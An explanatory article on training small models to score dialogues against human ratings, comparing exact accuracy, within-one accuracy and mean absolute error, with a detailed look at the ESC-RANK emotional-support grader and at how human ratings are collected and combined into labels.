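# Training small models to score dialogue against human ratings, with exact and within-one accuracy

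## What a dialogue grader does and how its scores are compared with human ones

A dialogue grader is a language model that reads a conversation and gives it a score, usually a whole number on a short scale such as 1 to 5. Developers train it on conversations that people have already rated, so that it gives a new conversation the score those people would have given. They can use the scores to compare versions of a chatbot or to monitor the quality of its live conversations. The grader can be small. One track of the 2025 Dialog System Technology Challenge, a research competition, limited entrants to models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues built some of their entries on a model with 395 million parameters (*Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, 2025).

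To build a grader, developers have people score a set of dialogues according to instructions. They train a model on most of the scored dialogues and keep the rest as a test. The grader then scores each test dialogue, and the developers compare its scores with the human ones. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, did this for spoken conversation. Crowd workers rated 1,486 dialogues from 1 to 5 on 18 aspects of human-likeness, such as rhythm and emotional expression, and experts reviewed the ratings. A model learned to predict the scores, and a simple classifier used its predictions to tell machine speakers from human ones. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ESC-Eval*, trained a grader called ESC-RANK on human ratings of emotional-support conversations.

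A general language model can also score dialogue without being trained on the ratings. The user describes the scale in a prompt and asks for a number, and a model used this way is called a prompted judge. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that call software tools, uses prompted judges. It calls the judge once for each of five aspects, including relevance and factual correctness, and the judge returns one of five levels with a short justification. A grader is called a reward model when its scores are used to train another model to produce replies that score highly.

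### Why people train graders

A dialogue grader imitates human ratings, which are slow to collect. Chatbot developers would like to test every version of their system, including each combination of settings, but *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) noted that human evaluation often takes too much time and money for that. Eight years later, Elizabeth and colleagues made the same point and added that human raters can be inconsistent. Companies with live products also have a problem of scale. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concerns conversational systems at Alibaba, where tests that show different versions to different users need more ratings than people can supply. User behaviour is a poor substitute for ratings because a long session may mean that the user was either absorbed or confused.

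For years the usual automatic measure was word overlap. BLEU, designed for machine translation, counts the words and short word sequences that a reply shares with a reference reply written by a person. This works tolerably for translation, where good versions of a sentence resemble one another, but good replies in a conversation can be quite different. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines and suggests something active, while the model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both are sensible, but the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

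Liu and colleagues also measured how well such scores track human ratings. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap measure, a version of BLEU, reached 0.36. On technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, no measure they tried had a correlation distinguishable from zero. Ratings from two randomly chosen halves of the judges correlated at about 0.95, so inconsistent human ratings don't explain these low correlations. A later paper, *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), reports an even worse result for word overlap. It found a correlation of −0.88 between BLEU and human evaluation, meaning that a higher BLEU score tended to go with a lower human one. This figure is Pearson's coefficient, which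 uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks.

Lowe and colleagues trained a neural model called ADEM to predict human ratings directly. They collected 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations, each with one human score for appropriateness. On 616 held-out replies, ADEM's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.43, against 0.06 for BLEU. This was a large improvement, but ADEM's scores still matched the human ones only loosely. ADEM was also given a reference reply to help it score each conversation, which many later graders do without.

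Prompted judges have since become the common alternative, and they need no ratings to start. The case for training now rests largely on price and on fit to a particular group of raters. Sun and colleagues had experts rate 700 user sessions from 1 to 5, then fitted a small statistical model that predicts the score from a language model's internal state, without the language model having to write out a verdict. Scoring 100,000 sessions cost about 4 dollars with their 8-billion-parameter version and 124 dollars with Qwen3-Max, a large prompted judge. Both reached 0.73 agreement with the experts on Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that corrects for chance and gives large disagreements more weight. A 14-billion-parameter version reached 0.80. These figures come from one company's traffic, and a stronger prompted judge might do better, since rules on where the data could go kept GPT-5 and similar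 models out of the comparison.

A trained grader can also do worse than a prompted one. In the 2025 challenge, the trained graders that Elizabeth and colleagues entered did well on some aspects during development but worse on the official test, where a prompted model with 8 billion parameters had a higher average correlation than any of their entries. The graders had few dialogues to train on, and the human scores in the test covered different ranges from those in the training data.

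### One dialogue or two, one turn or all of them

A grader can score a single dialogue or reply on a scale (pointwise scoring) or pick the better of two (pairwise scoring). *ESC-Judge* (Madani and Srihari, 2025) uses pairwise scoring to compare emotional-support chatbots. Two chatbots hold separate sessions with the same simulated help-seeker, and a judge model decides which session showed more of a given counselling skill. The judge's choices matched those of PhD-level annotators in 83% to 86% of cases, depending on the skill. Within-one accuracy does not apply to pairwise scoring, because a choice between two sessions cannot be one point off.

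Reward models blur the line somewhat. Most of them learn from pairs, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, yet they output a single number for a single reply. The standard method assumes that each reply has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

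If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning, and it gives the same 73% for scores of 12 and 11. Training therefore determines the differences between scores but not their absolute level, so a 4 from such a model need not correspond to a 4 from a human rater. Lambert notes that even when raters used a scale from 1 to 5, the most common practice is to keep only which reply did better, so a 5 against a 2 counts the same as a 5 against a 4. Exact and within-one accuracy make sense only for a grader that scores on the raters' scale.

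How much of the conversation a score covers also matters. ADEM scored single replies, while the graders at Alibaba score whole sessions. *AnthroDial* (2026), a benchmark of how human-like language models are in social conversation, averages the scores of individual messages, scores the whole dialogue separately, and weights the two results equally. The two scores can differ, as when an assistant asks the same reasonable question three times and each turn is acceptable on its own but the conversation is irritating. A grader that predicts ratings of single turns well may therefore not predict ratings of whole dialogues well, and an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows whether the raters saw single turns or whole dialogues.

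### Ordinal scores

A rating from 1 to 5 is an ordinal score, which means its levels have an order but the steps between them need not be equal. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, make the same point about essay marks. Suppose a rating guide for support conversations reserves 1 for harmful advice and 2 for useless advice, while a 5 is only slightly warmer than a 4. The difference between 1 and 2 then matters far more than the difference between 4 and 5, although each is one point.

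People still do arithmetic on such scores. *ToolTurns* codes its five levels as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and takes a weighted average over the five aspects, which treats every step as the same size. This is convenient and often harmless. But any measure defined in terms of "one point" counts levels on the rating form, and how much a one-level difference matters depends on how the guide describes those levels.

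### Exact accuracy, within-one accuracy and mean absolute error

Suppose that people and a grader have scored the same five dialogues.

| Dialogue | Human score | Grader's score | Distance | Exact? | Within one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | no | yes |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | yes | yes |
| C | 4 | 5 | 1 | no | yes |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | yes | yes |
| E | 5 | 2 | 3 | no | no |

Exact accuracy is the share of items on which the grader gives the same score as the human label. Here that is two out of five, or 40%. Within-one accuracy is the share on which the grader is at most one point away. It includes exact matches, so it is never lower than exact accuracy. Here it is four out of five, or 80%. Papers also call it soft accuracy, one-point tolerance, or exact-plus-adjacent agreement. Mean absolute error, for which lower is better, is the average distance in points between the grader's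 score and the human label, ignoring direction. Here it is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 3) / 5 = 1.0.

The grader is thus right 40% of the time if only exact matches count, and 80% of the time if scores within one point also count. The average error also reflects how large each miss is. The raters gave dialogue E the top score and the grader gave it a 2. If the grader had given it a 3 or a 1 instead, both accuracies would be the same, but the average error would be 0.8 with the 3 and 1.2 with the 1. However, the average error doesn't show how the misses are distributed. A grader that scored the five dialogues 2, 4, 5, 5 and 4 would miss each by exactly one point. Its average error would also be 1.0, with an exact accuracy of 0% and a within-one accuracy of 100%.

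Some graders, such as the one at Alibaba, output fractional scores, which must be rounded to whole numbers before exact accuracy can be computed. Rounding can also change within-one accuracy. If the human score is 3 and the grader outputs 4.4, the raw difference is 1.4 and the item counts as a miss, but if the output is rounded to 4, it is within one. Two papers can therefore report different within-one figures for identical outputs. Other common measures include weighted kappa, which accounts for the size of an error, and rank correlation, which compares the order of the items.

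### Where the one-point tolerance comes from

Counting scores that differ by one point as agreement comes from essay marking and predates dialogue graders. Examiners who mark the same essay often give slightly different scores. According to *Computer Reader Agreement for the GRE Writing Assessment* (Powers, 2000), many writing tests traditionally report how often two readers agree, either exactly or within one point. *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability* (Stemler, 2004) describes counting adjacent scores as a popular modification of plain percentage agreement that avoids the long training raters need to agree exactly.

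Some examinations also used the one-point tolerance to decide whether an essay needed a third reader. Two people read each essay for the GMAT, the business-school admission test, and scored it from 0 to 6. Rudner, Garcia and Welch (2006), in *An Evaluation of the IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System*, explain that a third reader stepped in only if the two scores differed by more than one point. A one-point difference needed no action, so it was natural to count it as agreement. Once enough essays on a topic had human scores, a scoring program could replace one of the two readers, and its developers measured it by the same standard.

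*Findings from the 2012 West Virginia Online Writing Scoring Comparability Study* (Hixson and Rhudy, 2013) shows why it might make sense to count scores within one point as agreement. Pairs of educators scored school essays from 1 to 6 on five traits, and Hixson and Rhudy compared their scores with each other and with those of the state's scoring program. For third-grade essays, the two educators gave the same score 45% to 53% of the time, depending on the trait, and came within one point 89% to 94% of the time. The program and an educator gave the same score on 43% to 57% of essays and came within one point on 92% to 98%. It would be unfair to expect a program to match one educator's score every time when a second educator did so about half the time. However, about 40% of the educators had not met the study's standards for consistent scoring, and Hixson and Rhudy drew no firm conclusion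 about the program from these numbers.

In the GMAT evaluation, which covered six essay topics, two human readers came within one point of each other on 94% to 98% of essays, and the scoring program came within one point of the human score on 96% to 98%. A cruder program that used only word counts did so on 70% to 77%. Rudner and colleagues also drew scores at random, in the proportions in which candidates usually receive them, and these came within one point of the human score 54% to 57% of the time. Most candidates receive a 3, 4 or 5, so a random score is seldom far off. A dialogue scale from 1 to 5 has two fewer levels than the GMAT's, so coming within one point is even easier, other things being equal. A grader that does so on 90% of dialogues may have learned what the raters valued, or little more than which scores they usually give.

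## A complete example: ESC-RANK, a grader for emotional-support conversations

In 2024 Zhao and colleagues reported that ESC-RANK, their grader for emotional-support conversations, came within one point of the human score on about 99% of test dialogues and matched it exactly on about 71%. In these conversations a distressed person, the seeker, talks to a supporter who tries to comfort and advise them. To compare chatbots as supporters without hiring people to chat with each one, the researchers had a language model play the seeker and asked annotators to rate the resulting dialogues. They then trained ESC-RANK on the ratings so that it could score future chatbots.

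### Producing the dialogues

To give each simulated seeker a problem to talk about, Zhao and colleagues took posts and conversations from seven public datasets on emotional support and mental health, five in English and two in Chinese. They used GPT-4 to condense these into role cards, which are short notes of a person's age, gender, occupation and problem. One card describes someone who is hurt that they weren't invited to a friend's house party. GPT-4 and then human workers removed weak cards, such as those that named an emotion but not the event behind it. This left 2,801 cards. The main test used 655 high-quality ones, which also gave the causes and consequences of the event.

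General chatbots were poor at acting distressed. When GPT-4 played the seeker, its language was too formal and its negative feelings tended to vanish after two or three turns. The researchers therefore built ESC-Role by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 3,390 emotional-support dialogues with matching role cards, plus general role-playing data. People who compared ESC-Role's dialogues with the original dialogues the cards were based on found it hard to say which were more like real human conversation.

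ESC-Role then talked with each chatbot for five turns per card. The English dialogues used 14 chatbots, and the Chinese dialogues used 12 of those 14. They included GPT-4 and ChatGPT, smaller general models, and models fine-tuned for counselling or emotional support. With 331 English cards and 324 Chinese ones, the total was 331 × 14 + 324 × 12 = 8,522 dialogues.

### The rating scales and the raters

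Annotators scored every dialogue from 0 to 4 on seven dimensions: fluency, expression (how varied and rich the replies are), empathy, information (the quality and number of suggestions), skill, humanoid (how human the chatbot seems) and overall. Three of the scales run roughly as follows.

| Score | Information | Humanoid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only ineffective suggestions, some possibly harmful | Rigid, with no grasp of the content | The rater dislikes the assistant |
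| 1 | Ineffective suggestions, or none | Structured or robot-like replies | No particular feelings |
| 2 | Fewer than five suggestions, some effective; or many that miss the root of the problem | More than two signs of a language model | Okay, might use it again |
| 3 | More than five suggestions, some ineffective; or fewer than five, all very effective | One or two signs of a language model | Would choose to use it |
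| 4 | Many suggestions, all effective | No apparent difference from a human friend | Would use it and recommend it to friends |

The steps between scores are unequal. For information, a 0 can mean harmful advice and a 1 no advice, while a 3 and a 4 may differ by one weak suggestion. Other levels differ only slightly. For expression, a 1 means monotonous form and thin content, and a 2 means monotonous form or thin content. Level 3 for expression repeats the description of level 3 for fluency word for word, so it gave annotators no guidance about variety.

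Ten annotators spent two weeks scoring the dialogues, and five people then spent another two weeks reviewing the scores. The annotators were postgraduate students, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, with two from psychology or mental health. None was a native English speaker, though all were proficient. The work produced 59,654 ratings, one final score for each of the 8,522 dialogues on each of the seven dimensions.

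Zhao and colleagues don't report how often two annotators agreed. The review doesn't provide this figure either, because a person checking an existing score isn't giving an independent second opinion. This makes the 71% hard to judge. It is close to the best anyone could expect if a second annotator would have matched the first on 75% of dialogues, but it leaves much room for improvement if they would have matched on 95%.

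The annotators also read these conversations without taking part in them. In a smaller test, people played the seeker themselves, using 20 cases from ESConv, a set of human emotional-support conversations, and then rated the chatbots they had talked to. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.46 with those from the ESC-Role procedure. This was much higher than the correlations for word-overlap measures in the same test, but it fell to 0.09 for empathy and about zero for fluency. The researchers attribute this to nearly all the chatbots doing well on these two dimensions under their procedure, which leaves few differences to rank. Even so, a grader that predicts what readers of a transcript think may not predict what the person in the conversation thinks.

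### Training and results

ESC-RANK was fine-tuned from InternLM2-7B-Chat, an open model with seven billion parameters. The release page, *ESC RANK*, offers the grader as a set of LoRA checkpoints. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Zhao and colleagues split the rated data at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. A random split puts dialogues from the same chatbots in both the training and test data, so the results do not show how well ESC-RANK scores chatbots absent from its training data, which is what it was built to do.

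The researchers compared ESC-RANK with two prompted judges, GPT-4 and InternLM2 without the extra training. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage for Chinese, then English. The original table does not label the two figures, but an earlier table in the paper puts Chinese first, and the percentages fit test sets of about 779 Chinese and 927 English dialogues, a fifth of the dialogues in each language.

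| Dimension | ESC-RANK, exact | GPT-4, exact | InternLM2, exact | ESC-RANK, within one | GPT-4, within one | InternLM2, within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 88.45 / 81.66 | 35.82 / 25.89 | 31.84 / 17.15 | 99.87 / 99.24 | 95.51 / 89.21 | 93.07 / 72.82 |
| Expression | 65.72 / 68.39 | 60.59 / 66.02 | 27.09 / 26.21 | 99.49 / 99.67 | 96.53 / 99.57 | 54.94 / 56.09 |
| Empathy | 69.70 / 77.02 | 41.46 / 48.11 | 19.38 / 14.56 | 99.10 / 98.71 | 88.58 / 94.28 | 80.74 / 84.90 |
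| Information | 75.10 / 77.02 | 56.35 / 68.28 | 35.94 / 32.58 | 98.97 / 99.46 | 94.22 / 98.27 | 83.83 / 88.03 |
| Skill | 79.72 / 68.61 | 27.98 / 38.83 | 32.34 / 27.50 | 96.79 / 99.57 | 82.03 / 91.80 | 84.85 / 91.15 |
| Humanoid | 57.51 / 70.77 | 1.02 / 3.02 | 22.85 / 25.89 | 98.84 / 98.17 | 32.48 / 35.06 | 52.25 / 66.77 |
| Overall | 57.89 / 55.45 | 1.80 / 1.73 | 8.04 / 6.04 | 99.49 / 99.35 | 15.15 / 17.04 | 48.27 / 46.28 |
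| Published average | 70.53 / 71.27 | 32.15 / 35.98 | 25.50 / 21.42 | 98.93 / 99.17 | 72.07 / 75.03 | 79.59 / 76.56 |

ESC-RANK's exact accuracy was 38 percentage points higher than GPT-4's in Chinese and 35 points higher in English. Training accounts for its performance, because the same model without that training matched the human scores in English only 21% of the time, close to the 20% expected from picking one of the five levels at random.

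Zhao and colleagues allow a one-point error because "human scoring may not always have a clear-cut boundary". Their scales support this reasoning in places where two levels differ only by a single "and" or "or". But the tolerance applies to every step, including the one between harmful advice and no advice.

Within-one accuracy also hides most of the variation in ESC-RANK's performance. It never falls below 96%, while exact accuracy ranges from 55% to 88% across the dimensions and languages. The two measures can rank the dimensions differently. In Chinese, skill has the second-highest exact accuracy but the lowest within-one accuracy. ESC-RANK missed the human score for skill on 20% of dialogues, and about one in six of those misses was by two points or more. It missed the overall score on 42% of dialogues, but only about one in eighty of those misses was that large. Whether ESC-RANK is better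 at scoring skill or the overall score depends on whether small or large errors matter more.

### How GPT-4 compares on the two measures

For expression, the one-point tolerance makes GPT-4 look almost as good as the trained grader. In English, GPT-4 reaches 99.57% and the trained grader 99.67%, a difference of about one dialogue in 927. Exact accuracy is also close, at 66% for GPT-4 and 68% for the trained grader. However, the human scores for expression averaged between 2.3 and 2.9 for every chatbot in both languages, so even guessing the same score every time might seldom have missed by two points.

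GPT-4 does far worse on humanoid and overall, missing the human score by at least two points on about two thirds of dialogues for humanoid and more than four fifths for overall. These two dimensions produce most of ESC-RANK's advantage on the within-one measure. ESC-RANK leads GPT-4 by 27 points in Chinese and 24 in English across all seven dimensions, but by only 7 and 5 without these two.

On average, GPT-4 beats the untrained InternLM2 on both exact and within-one accuracy, although its lead shrinks from 6.8 points on exact accuracy to 0.9 on within-one accuracy in Chinese, and from 14.6 to 2.7 in English. The published averages put InternLM2 ahead on within-one accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues remark on this, but InternLM2's published averages are wrong. Its within-one scores on the seven dimensions average 71.14% in Chinese and 72.29% in English, not 79.59% and 76.56%.

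The humanoid and overall dimensions explain much of this narrowing. In English, GPT-4 trails InternLM2 on these two dimensions by an average of 14 points in exact accuracy and 30 points in within-one accuracy. Both judges were usually wrong, but InternLM2 was more often off by a single point, which counts as correct only under within-one accuracy. GPT-4 leads on the other five dimensions, but its lead shrinks from 26 points to 16 when many of InternLM2's errors there fall within the one-point tolerance.

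The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was so far off because it gives higher scores to text that it wrote or that resembles its own. The annotators easily recognised such text, for example by its bulleted suggestions, and marked it down. Their scores for how human the general chatbots seemed averaged only 1.0 to 1.7 out of 4.

A preference for its own style probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4's errors. General chatbots produced fewer than 60% of the dialogues, yet GPT-4 was at least two points off on 83% to 85% of the overall scores, so it must also have misjudged many dialogues by the counselling models. Some of those models had learned from ChatGPT's output, so the same preference could extend to them, but a general tendency to give high scores would also explain the figures. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) reports that GPT gives most conversations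 a 4 or a 5 when it scores them one at a time from 1 to 5. A model with this tendency will make only small errors on a dimension where people also give high scores, but it will be wrong by two or three points on one where they mostly give a 1.

### Whether five turns are enough

Madani and Srihari object that ESC-RANK was trained on conversations too short to cover the full course of emotional support. They give the length as "only five utterances", which seems too low. ESC-Eval's dialogues had five turns, which would be ten messages if a turn means one message from each side.

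Even at ten messages, an ESC-RANK training dialogue is only about a third as long as the human conversations in ESConv, which average 29.5 messages according to *Is ChatGPT Equipped with Emotional Dialogue Capabilities?* (2023). The conversations behind the simulated seekers in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) are also longer, averaging about 17 turns.

Length matters partly because counselling happens in stages. Madani and Srihari use the psychologist Clara Hill's model, which has three: exploring the problem, gaining insight into it and deciding on action. A supporter with five turns may have to rush to advice or never reach it. Length also affects the ratings directly, because the information scale partly counts suggestions and the humanoid scale counts signs of a language model. A chatbot that shows one such sign every five turns would get a 3 for humanoid in a five-turn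 dialogue and a 2 in a fifteen-turn one, although its behaviour had not changed. A grader trained only on short dialogues cannot learn from them how length affects the scores.

Madani and Srihari's own framework, ESC-Judge, allows up to 20 turns per session. Two language models talking to each other tend to end up repeating thanks and farewells, so a small classifier stops the session once the conversation is over. The judge model then compares pairs of sessions on nine skills, three for each of Hill's stages. It compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.

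ESC-Judge compared six chatbots, made from three language models with and without instructions based on Hill's book. Each of the 15 pairings met 25 simulated seekers, which gave 375 comparisons. The chatbots with the instructions did better at all three stages. This is a useful check that the judge can detect the differences it should, but a fairly easy one, since the nine skills come from the same book as the instructions. Because ESC-Judge only picks a winner, it does not show how accurately a trained grader would score a long session, which would take human ratings of long sessions to measure.

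Later results give some indirect support to the objection. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots both in ESC-Eval's five-round format and on SAGE, a test of up to 20 rounds that tracks a simulated seeker's emotional state. InternVL3.5, with a prompt that set out the steps of support, and Qwen3-VL, with a simple prompt, scored 84.6 and 84.2 out of 100 in the short format, but 48.7 and 72.5 on SAGE. The two tests differ in more than length, and prompted judges produced the short-format scores, so these results are not direct evidence about ESC-RANK. They do show that two chatbots can score alike over five rounds and still differ greatly on a longer test. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* also criticises evaluations based on short, static dialogues, and judges chatbots by whether they improve and stabilise a user's emotional state over time.

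### What later work has taken from it

Several later projects have used ESC-Eval's materials but scored dialogues with prompted judges. Wang and colleagues reused its scenarios and ESC-Role, but had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 score the dialogues. They also dropped the skill and overall dimensions and added safety. They checked the automatic scores against 200 samples they annotated by hand and considered the accuracy acceptable.

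*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) takes its descriptions of empathy, information and humanoid almost unchanged from ESC-Eval, where they were written to guide human annotators, and adds a fourth criterion for the choice of support strategy. GPT-4o-mini scores replies on the four criteria, and the method uses these scores as a reward when building training data for a supporter model.

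Researchers may prefer prompted judges because they are convenient. A researcher who wants to add a dimension such as safety can write a new prompt in an afternoon, whereas ESC-RANK would need new human ratings and more training. But a prompted judge may score the new dimension badly, as GPT-4 did on the humanoid scale.

*TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses ESC-Eval's scale from 0 to 4 and four of its dimensions: fluency, diversity (which ESC-Eval calls expression), information and humanoid. It adds a fifth dimension for whether the user accepts the suggestions. A prompted model scores dialogues of up to 15 turns. It gave the nine chatbots between 79 and 97 out of 100 for humanoid, while ESC-Eval's human annotators had given general chatbots between 25 and 42 on the same 100-point range. Part of the rise may be real, because the chatbots in TEA-Bench are newer and had instructions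 to be concise, and Sui and colleagues report that a human evaluation supported their automatic scores. However, a judge model that scores too high would also produce this pattern.

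## Collecting the human scores and finding out how far raters agree

Nobody knows how often two of ESC-RANK's annotators would have agreed. Their agreement would have depended on the dialogues and the rating task, including what they scored, the scale and the instructions. Developers who collect several ratings per dialogue must turn them into one label, and the rule they use determines which answer counts as correct.

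### Turns or whole dialogues

People sometimes agree far more about a single reply than about a conversation. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) compared the two kinds of rating on requests to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Annotators' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with one another when they rated each response by itself, but only 0.26 when they rated the interaction up to that point. The interaction ratings also correlated less with the users' own satisfaction, at 0.36 compared with 0.76 for the single-response ratings.

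*Interaction Matters* (2024), a study of conversations in English as a second language, reports almost no such gap, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 for labels of whole dialogues and 0.64 for features of single utterances. Its annotators had a guide that explained each label, and this may affect agreement more than the length of the text does.

Developers who have only turn ratings usually average them to get a dialogue score, but *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that the average tracked the dialogue scores of outside readers and not those of the people who had held the conversation. Later turns also counted for more than earlier ones. *Soda-Eval* (2024) uses the lowest turn score, since a dialogue with one critical error is unlikely to be good. But this gave most of its dialogues a 2, which leaves a grader little to learn. Collecting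 both turn and dialogue ratings is safer. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023), annotators see the whole dialogue, rate every turn from "terrible" to "excellent", and then rate the user's overall satisfaction.

### The number of levels

Some questions need only two levels. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) let raters answer "no", "somewhat" or "yes" for most qualities of a dialogue, but only "no" or "yes" when rating consistency, because a dialogue either contains a contradiction or doesn't. It used five levels for the overall impression.

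For broader judgments, the range of the scale seems to have little effect on how well people agree. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all scores for an item are identical. For the average of the twelve students, the correlation was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 on the three scales. Agreement between the students' average scores and the models' varied more, at 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840. The 0–10 scale gave the lowest agreement overall but the highest on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions that supplied only 25 of the items.

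Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested rating scales for prompted judges on single sentences. People rated the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences each from 1 to 7, with 10 raters per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. Ten language models then scored the same sentences on four scales, with three prompts of increasing detail. The table gives the results converted to the 1–7 scale. Bias is the absolute difference between a judge's average score and the average human score, and error is the mean absolute error per sentence.

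| Judge's scale | Bias, sentiment | Bias, toxicity | Error, sentiment | Error, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 (decimals) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The scale from −3 to 3 made the judge models overrate toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models interpreted zero as "neutral", although it was the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Changing only the scale shifted one judge's bias by up to 0.93 points. Prompts that described every level reduced the problem.

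The two finer scales had the smallest errors, but rounding probably explains part of this. The human labels were averages such as 4.4, and a judge that can only answer in whole numbers will miss 4.4 by at least 0.4. Li and colleagues removed this limit by allowing fractions on every scale, and found no advantage for 0–100 over 0–5. Neither study involved training a grader on the ratings. For a trained grader, the sensible choice is still the scale the raters used. Within-one figures from different scales are not comparable, because one point is a quarter of the range from 1 to 5 and a hundredth of the range from 0 to 100.

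### Instructions and training

If the levels of a scale have no descriptions, each rater has to decide what the numbers mean. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their raters a phrase for every level, such as "noticeable negativity or mild stereotyping" for a toxicity score of 3. They also discarded answers from people who failed attention checks or finished too quickly. Even so, alpha was 0.86 for sentiment but only 0.68 for toxicity, so describing every level does not ensure that people agree about what is offensive.

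*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), a checklist for human evaluation, advises against rating scales for matters such as truthfulness, where raters can check individual facts instead. It also warns that new guidelines take a few rounds to settle. A pilot round shows where the wording is unclear. During the collection of HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, raters needed to know whether a reply's coherence included its fit with earlier turns, and how to score helpfulness when the user's request was unclear. Raters who answer such questions differently will keep disagreeing, even if they read carefully.

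### How many people should rate each dialogue

With a fixed budget, developers can collect ratings for more dialogues or more ratings per dialogue. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than two ratings on half as many documents. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the best way to divide the ratings depends on the measure. More items help most if the measure counts the items on which one system beats another. More ratings per item also help if the measure uses the size of the errors, as mean absolute error does, and as many as 100 could be worthwhile.

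Raters also have habits, such as general strictness, that carry over from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits and found that each item needed still more raters. For mean absolute error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations with safety ratings, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

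Few developers of a dialogue grader can pay for that. All these results also concern comparisons between systems, which have different requirements from training and testing a grader. Random errors in single ratings partly cancel out over a large training set, so one rating per dialogue may be enough there. The test set needs at least two independent ratings per dialogue so that developers can measure how far raters agree.

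Averages over many raters can make individual raters look more consistent than they are. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. If one rater's scores have reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

On the MT-Bench items, the average rating from Li and colleagues' twelve student raters had a reliability of 0.90 on the 0–5 scale. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single student's ratings had a reliability of about 0.43, and the average of three students' ratings would have reached about 0.69.

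### From several ratings to one label

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on predicting human disagreement. In one example, someone walks into a room, Steve says "hi!", and the reply is "hi". Four people rated how sarcastic the reply was from 1 to 6, and gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2. The most common score is 1. The mean is 1.75, which rounds to 2. The median is 1.5, which could round to 1 or 2. Whether a grader that answers 1 is correct therefore depends on how the ratings are combined into one score.

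The mean uses all the ratings, but it can produce a label that isn't close to any rater's score. In another example, four people judged whether two questions about seeing aliens mean the same thing, on a scale from −5 to 5. Their scores were −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean is 1.25, which rounds to 1. A grader that outputs 1 would get credit for an exact match, even though 1 is at least two points from every rater's score.

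Rounding matters most with two raters. If they differ by one point, their average always ends in a half, and the rounding rule determines which of the two scores becomes the label. Rounding halves up turns 2.5 into 3, while Python's built-in function gives 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. In the West Virginia essay study, pairs of educators differed by exactly one point on roughly 40% of third-grade essays, so if their scores had been averaged, the labels for all of those essays would have depended on the rounding rule.

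Averaging also pulls labels towards the middle. On a scale from 1 to 5 with three raters, a rounded mean of 5 requires at least two 5s and a 4. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that no sentence they considered as an example of extreme toxicity averaged 7, so they accepted averages of 6.7 or higher. Labels that cluster in the middle also make high within-one accuracy easier to reach.

The median is less sensitive than the mean to one stray rating. Scores of 1, 5 and 5 have a median of 5 and a mean of 3.7. A majority vote ignores the order of the levels and needs a rule for ties. In *What is wrong with you?* (2022), three crowd workers scored each chatbot reply 0, 1 or 2, and one of the researchers settled the ties. With three raters and three levels, a tie means that every rater chose a different score, so the researcher chose the label for the replies on which raters disagreed most. Agreement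 between the raters was low, with an alpha of 0.31.

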